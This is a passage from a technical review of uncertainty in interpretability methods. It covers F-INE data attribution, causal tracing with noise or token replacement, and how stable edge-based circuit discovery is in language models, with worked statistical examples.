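The t-test uses the variance only to measure noise around the mean. If removing an example changed outputs from always 0.5 to half 0 and half 1, the mean would stay at 0.5 and the test would have no change to detect. Panda and colleagues instead ask how easily one could tell from a model's output whether its training data included the example. They describe two harmful examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. The mean improvement is the same, but removing the first is better for someone who will train once, and removing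 the second may be better for someone who will train many models and keep the best.

Their test has two error rates. Let α be the chance of deciding that the example was absent when it was present, and β the chance of deciding that it was present when it was absent. F-INE combines them into the score

µ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. Error rates of 5% and 20% give a score of 2.49, and a score of 0 means that the test does no better than guessing.

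If the two distributions are normal with the same width, µ is the same at any threshold between "present" and "absent". Panda and colleagues argue that a single score is enough because training consists of many small, similar steps, whose combined effect on the test approaches the normal case. But final outputs can depart from that case. Adding normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each of the outputs that split from 0.5 into 0 and 1 gives a score of 2 at a threshold of 0.7, 0 at 0.5 and −2 at 0.3. The test detects a large change, but the sign of the score is arbitrary.

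Estimating the error rates directly would require retraining the model hundreds of times. F-INE instead takes checkpoints from one run and compares the test example's gradient with the gradients of two random batches, one with the suspect data and one without it. It subtracts an auxiliary model's corresponding values to reduce trends during training, then reports the µ of largest magnitude over all thresholds. However, the main model trains on the suspect data throughout, so the scores reflect variation between checkpoints, which may differ from the variation between separately trained models.

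Panda and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B on data that included 50 instructions with responses biased against Joe Biden. F-INE ranked more than 60% of these instructions in the top 20% of training examples, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that averages gradient similarities over checkpoints. One subtly biased instruction was in F-INE's top 10% but not among LESS's highest-ranked examples. The average similarities with and without it were close, but one distribution had a long tail.

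F-INE's scores also varied less between seeds. Over three training runs, the ratio of the standard deviation of an example's score to the absolute value of its mean was on average 64% lower than for LESS. Part of this difference may come from choosing the threshold with the largest score, which pushes scores away from zero and so lowers the ratio. When the methods were used to find mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, the share found by F-INE had a variance of 0.01 over three runs, compared with 0.02 for TracIn and influence functions and 0.03 for TRAK. These figures measure the stability of the method, whereas the earlier Bayesian analysis also measured how much the true effect of removing an example varies.

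### Choosing the mean, the single model or the spread

If a developer is choosing data for one future training run and wants the lowest expected loss, the mean is the right target, because the seed is still unknown and the spread doesn't affect expected loss. The spread does matter if the developer plans to train several models and keep the best. In Panda and colleagues' example, removing the second harmful training example gives a 65% chance that at least one of ten models will gain the full percentage point.

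An audit of a deployed system calls for single-model attribution. If the developer didn't keep the records this requires, an average over retrained models can show what is typical of such models, and their spread indicates how far the deployed one might differ. If the developer responds to a complaint by deleting a person's data and retraining with a new seed, the complainant will face a new draw from the distribution of retrained models, so the mean and spread both matter.

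Even the variance and the Wasserstein distance may be poor guides to rare failures. In the table of medical scans, the removal that makes 2% of models output 0 has a smaller Wasserstein distance than the one that raises every output by 0.1. If an output of 0 means a missed disease, estimating the share of models that fail is better, but it requires retraining many models. At a 2% failure rate, 50 retrained models would include no failures 36% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 149.

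## Averaging over corrupted runs: causal tracing

Causal tracing aims to find which of a model's internal states carry the information behind an output. It keeps one trained model fixed and redraws the noise that corrupts its input. Researchers usually average the result over several noise draws per prompt and then over many prompts.

### Total and indirect effects

The method is a form of causal mediation analysis, which Judea Pearl described in 2001 and Vig and colleagues applied to gender bias in language models in 2020. Mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Exercise, for example, may lower blood pressure partly by reducing weight. The total effect is how much exercise changes a person's blood pressure. The indirect effect is how much their blood pressure would change if they didn't exercise but had the weight that exercise would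 have produced.

In causal tracing, the cause is the prompt, the outcome is the probability of the correct answer, and the intermediate variable is a hidden state, the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. For the three runs of Meng and colleagues, let P be this probability in the clean run, P* in the corrupted run and P*ₕ in the restored run. The restored run resets one hidden state, h, to its clean value, and the model computes everything after it as usual. The two effects are then

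total effect = P − P*

indirect effect of h = P*ₕ − P*

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, for example, the total effect is 0.8 and the indirect effect is 0.4. The indirect effects of different states don't have to add up to the total effect. If one state passes the answer on to another, restoring either one may recover the answer.

Using the same noise in the corrupted and restored runs makes the estimate more precise. Suppose P* and P*ₕ each have a variance of 1 across draws, and a correlation of 0.8 when they share noise. Their difference then has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. With separate noise the variance would be 2, so the same precision would take five times as many draws.

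### A thousand facts in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, completed correctly. For each statement, they drew ten samples of noise, each at three standard deviations. On average, the noise reduced the probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. They report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

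The average indirect effect was largest at the last token of the prompt in the final layers and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The effect in the final layers is unsurprising, because restoring the last state restores the whole output. The effect at the last subject token peaked at 8.7 points in layer 15, or 47% of the total effect.

The paper's appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0% at layer 15, which would make the effect only 6.5 points. This may be a mistake, because the appendix gives the same probability for a different experiment, where it does fit the reported effect of 6.6 points.

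In the other experiment, the researchers restored the outputs of the model's MLPs, the small feed-forward networks that process each token separately at every layer. Restoring one MLP output usually had a negligible effect, so they restored the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention, which moves information between tokens. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

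The effect of restoring a group of layers can't be divided evenly among the layers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restored MLP outputs one layer at a time and added up the effects of neighbouring layers. Restoring the same layers together gave a higher peak effect than the peak of these sums: 1.40 times as high for groups of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten.

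A large indirect effect also doesn't mean that the fact is stored in the restored state. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a clean state carries the results of all the clean computation before it. A state that the model needs can also have a small effect. If the model needs two states to produce an answer, restoring only one may do nothing, because the noise still affects the other. Each state then has an indirect effect of zero, however many noise draws one averages over.

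### Changing the noise

Meng and colleagues repeated the tracing with several other kinds of noise:

- Noise on the token after the subject, as well as on the subject, reduced the effects somewhat but left the pattern substantially the same.
- Gaussian noise with one standard deviation instead of three produced very small total effects, which made indirect effects hard to detect.
- Uniform noise between −3 and 3 standard deviations produced usable but smaller effects.
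- Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the token embeddings also produced usable but smaller effects.

The uniform noise was also weaker, with a standard deviation 3/√3 (about 1.7) times that of the embeddings, which may explain its smaller effects. The noise in the last test had roughly the same overall variance as the noise with one standard deviation, yet it damaged the predictions enough for tracing. The mean and direction of the noise therefore matter as well as its size.

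More recent results show how a single component's effect grows with the damage. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) traced a version of Qwen3 in which each layer has 128 small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to eight of them. The paper measured the difference between the logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) of the correct answer and one chosen wrong answer. The table gives averages over 128 facts for one expert in layer 44, and the last column divides the recovery by the drop.

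| Noise, in standard deviations of the embeddings | Drop caused by the noise | Recovery from restoring the expert | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.259 | 0.098 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 4.909 | 0.406 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 5.697 | 0.459 | 8.1% |
| 4 | 6.004 | 0.478 | 8.0% |

The expert's effect is almost five times as large at the highest noise level as at the lowest, but its share of the drop barely changes. An indirect effect reported without the total effect can therefore be misleading, because its size may depend largely on the noise level. These figures cover one expert and one family of noise, so other components may behave differently.

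### More draws or more prompts

Averaging over draws of noise and averaging over prompts reduce different kinds of variation. With m prompts and n draws for each, the average indirect effect has a variance of

(prompt variance)/m + (noise variance)/(mn)

where the prompt variance measures how much the true effect differs between prompts, and the noise variance how much one prompt's result differs between draws. The formula assumes that the prompts are an independent random sample. It has the same form as the earlier one for trained models and noisy copies of an image.

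Suppose that the prompt variance is 4, the noise variance is 1 and the budget is 100 draws in total.

| Prompts | Draws per prompt | Variance of the average over prompts | Variance of one prompt's own effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.41 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 4.01 | 0.01 |

Running 100 prompts with one draw of noise each is about eight times better than running ten prompts with ten draws each if the claim is about prompts in general. When the claim is about a single prompt, only more draws on that prompt make the estimate more precise.

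Each new prompt requires one more clean run, which adds little computation compared with the corrupted and restored runs. Tracing all 48 layers at one token with ten draws takes one clean run, ten corrupted runs and 480 restored runs.

With the variances in the example, Meng and colleagues' design of ten draws for each of 1,000 facts would give the overall average a variance of 0.0041. A single draw per fact would give 0.005, so the other nine draws would reduce the standard error by only 9%. They are more useful for the traces of individual facts, including exceptions such as "Windows Media Player", for which the decisive token is "Windows" rather than the last token of the name.

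Draws on the same prompt are correlated, like saliency maps from the same trained model, so the standard error should be based on how much the average varies from prompt to prompt. With ten prompts and ten draws each, the standard error is √0.41, or 0.64, whereas treating the 100 results as independent would give about 0.2.

Prompts about the same type of fact, such as people's native languages, may also produce more similar effects than prompts about facts chosen at random. In some analyses, Lu and colleagues therefore averaged the effects within each type of fact and treated each type, rather than each fact, as one observation.

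Lu and colleagues used only one draw of noise for each fact, which is efficient for estimating an average. However, they kept a fact only if the noise lowered its logit difference by at least 0.5, and they measured the effects with the same draw. A fact that usually withstands the noise could pass because of one unusually damaging draw. The result is an average over facts and draws for which the damage was large, and adding more facts selected in the same way would not change that. Measuring the effects with a separate draw would avoid reusing the noise that got the fact selected. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't average over repeated draws, though the main pattern persisted when they halved the threshold and doubled the number of facts.

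Researchers also have to decide how to weight groups of prompts. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) averages indirect effects within each dataset and then across datasets, so a small dataset counts as much as a large one. Suppose one dataset has 90 prompts with an average effect of 0.1 and another has 10 with an average of 0.5. Averaging the two datasets gives 0.3, the effect for a typical dataset, whereas averaging all 100 prompts gives 0.14, the effect for a typical prompt.

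### Ratios with a small denominator

Reporting an indirect effect as a share of the total effect is often useful, but the average share can be very misleading. The table shows two prompts.

| | Clean | Corrupted | Restored | Total effect | Indirect effect | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 3 |
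| Average | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 1.75 |

The average share of 1.75 comes almost entirely from the second prompt, where the noise had hardly any effect and a rise of 0.06 is large by comparison. It therefore doesn't show that restoring the state generally recovers far more than the noise removed. Dividing the average indirect effect by the average total effect instead gives 0.23/0.41 = 0.56.

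More draws may not solve the problem. If a prompt's true total effect is 0.02, the denominator will be very small even with a precise estimate. Computing a ratio for each draw is worse if the total effect varies around zero from draw to draw. A ratio with a Gaussian denominator generally has no finite mean, so the average over draws may never converge.

The ratio of averages is more stable because it weights each prompt by its total effect. In the example, the first prompt gets 98% of the weight. The ratio is useful for estimating how much of the overall damage a component repairs, but it reflects little of what happens on prompts that the noise barely affects. Lu and colleagues use this kind of ratio to compare the expert in layer 44 with the whole layer. The average recoveries were 0.463 and 0.901, so the expert accounted for 51% of the layer's average recovery. They resampled the facts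 and recalculated the ratio to get a confidence interval of 41% to 61%.

Another approach is to limit the extreme values. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, traced how a language model weighs conflicting estimates from several sources. They added noise of three standard deviations to the words that presented one source's methods and statistics, using ten draws. For each version of the prompt, they divided the recovery by the damage. The damage was sometimes close to zero, so they winsorized the resulting curves, replacing values below the 5th percentile with the 5th percentile and values above the 95th with the 95th.

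Winsorizing works only if the extreme values are rare enough. Suppose that 90 prompts resemble the first one in the table and ten resemble the second. The average share is 0.75, while the ratio of average effects is 0.51. Winsorizing at the 95th percentile leaves the average share unchanged because that percentile is 3. Reporting the raw total and indirect effects alongside any ratio lets readers see whether small denominators caused a high share. Pradhan and Goley interpret shares above 1 as amplification beyond the clean result, but a weak corruption can also produce them.

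### Replacing words instead of adding noise

All these averages depend on Gaussian noise being a suitable way to remove information from a prompt. The main alternative is to replace the subject with a similar one, for example "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", so that the corrupted run also has a natural input. The replacement must have the same number of tokens.

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with token replacement on GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. When they restored groups of MLP layers at the last subject token, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, close to where Meng and colleagues had found one. With token replacement, this peak was barely visible. Across group sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

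Zhang and Nanda then tested a smaller model, GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier work had identified a circuit for this task, consisting of attention heads, the components that draw information from selected earlier tokens. They corrupted the second "John", restored one head at a time and averaged the results over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average for all heads. The table gives the number of heads detected in each class when they measured effects as probabilities.

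| Class of head | Noise | Token replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Duplicate token | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| S-inhibition | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Negative name mover | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Induction | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Each method found six of the 13 heads, but the two sets differed. Every head in the table belongs to the known circuit, so neither set is simply spurious, but both are incomplete. The choice of which token to corrupt explains part of why the methods missed heads. When the researchers instead corrupted the first mentions of both names, almost all the methods found all three name movers.

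Zhang and Nanda suspect that the methods differ partly because noise pushes the model's activations outside the range that training produced. For example, the name movers, which copy a name to the output, gave the correct name an average of 0.58 of their attention on clean prompts. Token replacement kept this pattern but swapped the names. With noise, they gave the two names 0.26 and 0.21.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the noise disrupted something other than the information about which name to choose. Losing that information could by itself explain the divided attention. The S-inhibition heads normally give the name movers information about which name to avoid. Restoring these heads' values recovered the whole logit difference after token replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only 0.49 of it after noise. In the noise runs, the name movers did not return to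 their usual attention pattern even with those values restored.

Noise also changed the apparent role of one duplicate-token head. On clean prompts, the head helps the model by signalling that a name has occurred twice. Under noise, its usual attention pattern largely disappeared and its measured contribution became negative.

Averaging over more draws cannot remove this bias, because each draw is abnormal in much the same way. If the noise's standard deviation is three times that of the embeddings in every coordinate, a noisy embedding is typically √(1 + 3²) ≈ 3.2 times as far from the average embedding as a real token's embedding is. With hundreds or thousands of coordinates, nearly every draw lies close to this distance. The average therefore approaches the expected effect for these abnormal inputs, which may differ from the effect for natural ones.

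Zhang and Nanda describe their evidence as tentative and do not claim that results from noise are illusory or overly inflated. Noise doesn't always give the sharper peak. In some arithmetic tasks, token replacement gave stronger peaks in the MLP layers of another model, GPT-J. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement where possible, and consider noise an alternative when no suitable replacement exists.

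Adding noise and replacing the subject also remove different information, so their results could differ even if noise caused no abnormal behaviour. Noise can hide that the subject is a landmark, while replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum keeps that information. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in a prompt about which country a person leads. This comparison can reveal components that distinguish the two leaders, but not those that detect a political leader or prepare the model to name a country. A smaller effect after replacement may therefore be correct, since replacement tests only for what differs between the two subjects.

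### Probabilities or logits

How researchers measure the output can change the result as much as the corruption does. Zhang and Nanda corrupted GPT-2 XL's inputs with noise and added up the MLP effects over all layers. The total for the last subject token was 1.74 times the total for the middle subject tokens when they measured probabilities, but 0.77 times when they measured logit differences. The conclusion that the last subject token matters most therefore depends partly on the measure.

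One reason is that the same change in a logit can have very different effects on a probability. Adding 2 to the logit of the correct answer raises a probability of 0.1% to 0.7%, but a probability of 30% to 76%. An average of probability changes therefore mostly reflects prompts where the answer was already fairly likely.

Measuring probabilities can also hide components that work against the correct answer. After token replacement in the sentences about John and Mary, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a head couldn't reduce the average by more than 0.03. The threshold for detecting a negative effect was a drop of 0.027, close to that maximum. This explains why token replacement missed one of the two negative name movers in the table when the researchers measured probabilities, but found both when they measured logit differences.

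Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer logit differences but warn that they can rise without a real recovery. After a replacement, the model usually favours the wrong answer, so an intervention that merely disrupts the model can lower that answer's logit and so raise the difference. Recording the two logits separately shows which one changed.

### Choosing what to corrupt

In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda wrote that researchers had made little recent use of Gaussian noise, partly because noise that is slightly too weak can fail to remove the answer. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025), which studies how irrelevant context affects a model's answers, still uses it, at the same three standard deviations as Meng and colleagues. So do the two 2026 studies by Lu and colleagues and by Pradhan and Goley.

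*Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of a transformer that finds mathematical formulas, rejects noise because it can cause abnormal activations. One of its alternatives replaces a component's activation with the mean over a dataset. Another replaces the target token with many different tokens and uses the mean of the resulting activations. A mean can also be abnormal. If a component's activation is always either 1 or −1, its mean may be 0, which the component never produces. The third alternative avoids this problem by taking the activation from a single, closely related token, but the result then depends on the token chosen.

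Token replacement adds no random noise to average over, but the result can depend on which replacement is chosen. Averaging over several similar replacements reduces this dependence. Some corruptions are unsuitable because they change the number of tokens in the prompt, so its tokens no longer line up with those of the clean run. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) therefore restricts its tracing to word replacements and spelling errors, and excludes examples in which these change the number of tokens.

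Replacements that change different parts of a prompt can reveal different components. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studies how models count letters, using prompts such as "The number of a's in apple is". One corruption changes the word to "ada" and another changes the letter to "p". If a component had an effect of 0.6 with the first and 0 with the second, reporting only the average of 0.3 would hide that it responds only to the word.

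## Whether averaged effects give stable circuits

Causal tracing gives each component of a model an average effect. To explain a whole behaviour, researchers often keep only the components with the largest averages and call them a circuit. Each component is either in the circuit or out of it, so a small change in the averages can produce a different circuit.

### From edge scores to a circuit

Circuits often consist of edges, the connections that carry one component's output to the input of a later component. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in the breakdown that researchers commonly use. The usual procedure is as follows:

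1. Collect prompts for one task, each with a corrupted partner, and choose a measure of the output, such as a logit difference.
2. For each prompt, score every edge by how much the output depends on whether the edge carries its clean or its corrupted value.
3. Average each edge's scores over the prompts.
4. Keep the edges with the largest absolute averages, and drop any that no longer connect to the rest.
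5. Test the circuit by running the model with all the other edges set to their corrupted values.

Scoring every edge exactly takes two forward passes per edge and prompt, or about 65 million passes for 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates the score as

(clean value − corrupted value) × gradient of the output with respect to the edge's value

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this score for every edge on a prompt. The approximation assumes the output changes linearly between the two values, so it can be badly wrong if the gradient changes between them. EAP-IG, a version that uses integrated gradients, therefore averages the gradients at several points on the path from the corrupted input to the clean one.

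For example, let the output be a², and let the edge's value a go from 0 in the corrupted run to 1 in the clean run, so the true change in output is 1. EAP gives 2 if it takes the gradient at the clean end and 0 at the corrupted end. If a rises steadily along the path, the average gradient is 1 and EAP-IG is correct. If a rises as the square of the distance along the path, EAP-IG gives 2/3. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) proposes CEAP, which weights each gradient by how far a moves in that step. In this example, CEAP gives 1 for both paths.

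The points on the path are not random draws. Using more of them makes the score for one prompt more accurate, but it doesn't reduce the variation between prompts.

### How a threshold amplifies small errors

Suppose two edges have true average effects of 0.51 and 0.49, each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, and the circuit has room for only one edge. If the errors are independent, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.05 × √2, or 0.071. The weaker edge ranks higher in 39% of datasets. Two researchers with separate datasets would choose different edges 48% of the time, even though their estimates would be similar.

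The weaker edge ranks higher in 39% of datasets, and reducing that to 5% takes about 34 times as many prompts. Scoring both edges on the same prompts can also help, as sharing noise does in causal tracing. If the two edges' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the 39% falls to 26%.

Researchers usually compare two circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits with ten edges each have an index of 9/11, or 0.82, if they share nine edges, and 5/15, or 0.33, if they share five.

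### Repeating the discovery on resampled prompts

Méloux and colleagues first measured how much an edge's effect varies between prompts in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of the exact effect was often about half its mean, while the standard deviation of the EAP score was often larger than its mean. They attribute the higher ratio to approximation noise. But EAP's standard deviations were generally smaller than those of the exact effects. The ratio rose because the means shrank even more, so it doesn't directly measure how much noise EAP adds.

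They then tested whole circuits on three tasks: identifying the indirect object (as in the sentences about John and Mary), making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a year so that it is later than one in the prompt ("greater-than"). They drew 100 bootstrap datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each. They also tried new datasets of the same kind. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits and the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's.

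| Task and model | Jaccard, bootstrap | Jaccard, new datasets | Circuit error, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
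| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.21 |

The bootstrap index averages 0.56 over the eight rows. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges. Overlap was lower in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, and Méloux and colleagues conclude that reliable circuits are harder to find in more capable models.

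In the error column, the Llama circuits for the indirect-object task disagree with the full model on about two thirds of the prompts, and with the default settings they had only seven edges. They would be poor explanations even if they were perfectly stable. The perfect overlap for GPT-2 small on verb agreement is less impressive because the default circuit had only one edge.

New datasets gave more overlap than bootstrap datasets, which is also surprising because averages over a bootstrap dataset should vary about as much as averages over a new dataset of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more stable under changes in the prompts than its individual edges are under sampling noise. But for Llama-3.2-1B on the indirect-object task, the circuit error was 0.15 with new datasets and 0.66 with the bootstrap. The two conditions must therefore differ in more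 than how the researchers drew the prompts, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of resampling.

### Changing the method instead of the prompts

Changing how the scores are combined can change the circuit as much as changing the prompts does. If an edge has an effect of 1 on 40% of prompts and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.4 and its median is 0. An edge with an effect of 0.3 on every prompt has a mean and median of 0.3. The first edge therefore ranks higher by mean and the second ranks higher by median, regardless of the number of prompts.

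Méloux and colleagues compared circuits built from the sum and the median of the edge scores. The sum ranks the edges in the same order as the mean. In the instruction-tuned Llama model on the greater-than task, the sum gave 16 edges and the median gave 10. The overlaps they report with a 28-edge reference circuit imply that these two circuits shared at most three edges. In GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, the sum and the median gave the same 20 edges.

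The same figures show a weakness of the Jaccard index. All 16 edges found with the sum belong to the reference circuit, yet the index is only 16/28, or 0.57. A low value may mean that one circuit is a subset of the other.

They also corrupted GPT-2 small's inputs with Gaussian noise at amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The relative spread of the Jaccard index peaked at about 0.2, and different edges became important as the noise changed. As in causal tracing, changing the noise changes what the average estimates.

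Varying several settings at once for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small produced 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, so the selection was far from random. But only a handful of edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested a much larger set of choices for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. It combined published options for the discovery method, the corruption, the metric, the size threshold and other settings to produce 7,561 circuits. It then converted each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether early, middle or late layers dominate it. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs of circuits. This figure was 73.1% for pairs from the same random sample of prompts and 59.4% for pairs that used the same metric. In this experiment, the analyst's choices affected the statements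 far more than the sample of prompts did.

Much of the disagreement was about circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, statements about which layers dominated differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits.

### One average for several mechanisms

Even if every bootstrap dataset gives the same circuit, that circuit may not describe any single prompt. As with retrained models that rely on different features, the average can combine edges that the model never uses together. If the model uses only edge A on half the prompts and only edge B on the other half, both edges can consistently appear in the circuit.

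Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in practice when they identified a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts written from different templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also differed between templates on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, and in another model, Pythia-160M.

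This doesn't contradict the high overlap (0.80 on average) that Méloux and colleagues report after paraphrasing. If every dataset contains a similar mixture of templates, the averages can agree even though the templates use different edges. The proportions of the mixture then determine the circuit, so a dataset with different proportions could give a different one.

Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. They tested a limited set of templates, so their results can't show that every new phrasing needs a new circuit. But they do show that reusing a circuit on a different prompt is risky in practice. In one case, they patched a circuit found on one prompt to encourage plural verbs on another, and the model favoured singular verbs instead.

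Averages in causal tracing can hide differences of the same kind. In Meng and colleagues' average trace, MLPs matter at an early site, the end of the subject, and attention matters at a late site, the end of the prompt. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, reproduced this division in the average for GPT-2 XL, but report that many individual facts lack it. They show one fact for which MLPs matter at both sites, but don't say how common such facts are.

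The average also contained a weaker MLP effect at the late site, which Niu and colleagues take as evidence that their example is not a negligible exception. The average alone can't establish this, because an average late effect of one percentage point could come from one point on every fact, or from five points on a fifth of the facts and none on the rest. Plotting each fact's early and late effects would distinguish these cases.

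Wide variation in how well a circuit works across individual prompts is weaker evidence of different mechanisms. Wu and colleagues divided the circuit's effect on the output by the full model's effect and measured how far the ratio was from 1. For one prompt the distance was about 20, even though they had found the circuit using only that prompt. Such extreme values came mostly from prompts where the full model's effect was close to zero, the same small-denominator problem as in causal tracing.

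### Redundancy or estimation error

Instability may also reflect redundancy in the model. Suppose two edges each carry the answer and the model needs only one of them. Restoring either edge in a corrupted run recovers the answer, so the two have equal effects. If the circuit has room for only one, which one is included depends on chance, and both possible circuits work equally well. Averaging over more prompts won't settle which edge ranks higher, because their effects are equal.

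The result depends on the direction of the test. If one corrupts a single edge in an otherwise clean run, the other edge still supplies the answer, so both effects are zero and the circuit may contain neither edge.

Méloux and colleagues measured instability, which they distinguish from non-identifiability. A circuit is non-identifiable if more than one circuit would fit the data even with infinitely many prompts. Their results are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it. Several experiments could help show whether the instability comes from redundancy or estimation error.

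| Experiment | Expected with estimation error | Expected with redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Use many more prompts | Circuits converge | Interchangeable edges keep swapping |
| Run the circuits on new prompts | Some circuits work less well | Circuits work about equally well |
| Disable each circuit alone, then both | Disabling the one that matters does most of the damage | Most of the damage appears only when both are disabled |

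Some evidence suggests that estimation error causes part of the instability. In vision transformers, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits from repeated runs overlapped more as the number of images increased. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and found that CEAP's circuits overlapped across the sets at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more. If all the instability came from interchangeable edges, better scoring with the same amount of data would not help. However, a biased approximation can converge on the wrong edges.

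The evidence for redundancy is harder to interpret. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the circuits from the sum and the median shared almost no edges, yet both had a circuit error of 0.20 on greater-than. Four other settings gave errors of 0.19 or 0.20. Equal errors could mean that the circuits are interchangeable, or that none of these small circuits reproduces much of the model's behavior. Testing an empty circuit and random circuits of the same size would show what error to expect from circuits that capture no real mechanism.

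Mahale reports that Bayat Makou and colleagues found structurally different circuits that carry out the same computation, but his own results point the other way. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of examples, while chance alone would give about 59.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.015, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

This is good evidence against treating all 7,561 circuits as interchangeable, but it doesn't rule out redundancy among the circuits that work. A third of the 7,561 had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits were right about half the time. The largest were right on about 95% of examples and gave the same answer as each other on about 92%, though their mistakes rarely coincided, so they don't compute exactly the same thing. The median Jaccard index of 0.04 is also hard to interpret, because a ten-edge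 circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit has an index of 0.001 with it.

### Bootstrap reports and held-out prompts

Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating circuit discovery on at least 100 bootstrap datasets and reporting the average Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is at least 0.8. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share 89% of their edges. In the table above, only GPT-2 small's verb-agreement circuit, which has a single edge, reaches 0.8.

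Repeating everything 100 times takes 100 times as much computation, but researchers can often avoid this by saving each edge's score on each prompt and resampling the saved scores without running the model again. For GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts, that is about 32 million numbers, or 130 megabytes. Testing the 100 resulting circuits still requires new runs, and a larger model has many more edge scores to store.

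An average overlap doesn't show which edges are uncertain. *CIRCUS* (2026) reports how often each edge appears across different settings, and sorts them into core, contingent and noise edges. These frequencies depend on which settings the analyst includes. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead deletes random parts of the dataset, keeps the components that appear often enough and abstains on borderline ones. Its circuits were highly stable over 40 repetitions on 100 ImageNet classes, but each repetition used 1,000 random deletions.

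Abstaining can remove edges the model needs. If two interchangeable edges each appear in half the circuits, a rule that keeps only edges found in at least 80% of them will drop both. The remaining circuit will be very stable but may no longer reproduce the behaviour. A report of stability therefore has to include the circuit's error on prompts that weren't used to select it.

Lu and colleagues ran such a test on two language models, using 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert in each model and 128 other facts to measure the effects. In Qwen3, the chosen expert recovered 0.40 more of the logit difference than other active experts in the same layer. In Mixtral, the chosen expert recovered 0.175 less than the others, so the held-out results did not support singling it out. Yet restoring the pair of experts that Mixtral had selected for each fact recovered 0.303 more than restoring random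 pairs, which suggests that the layer's average effect was real but did not come from one expert.

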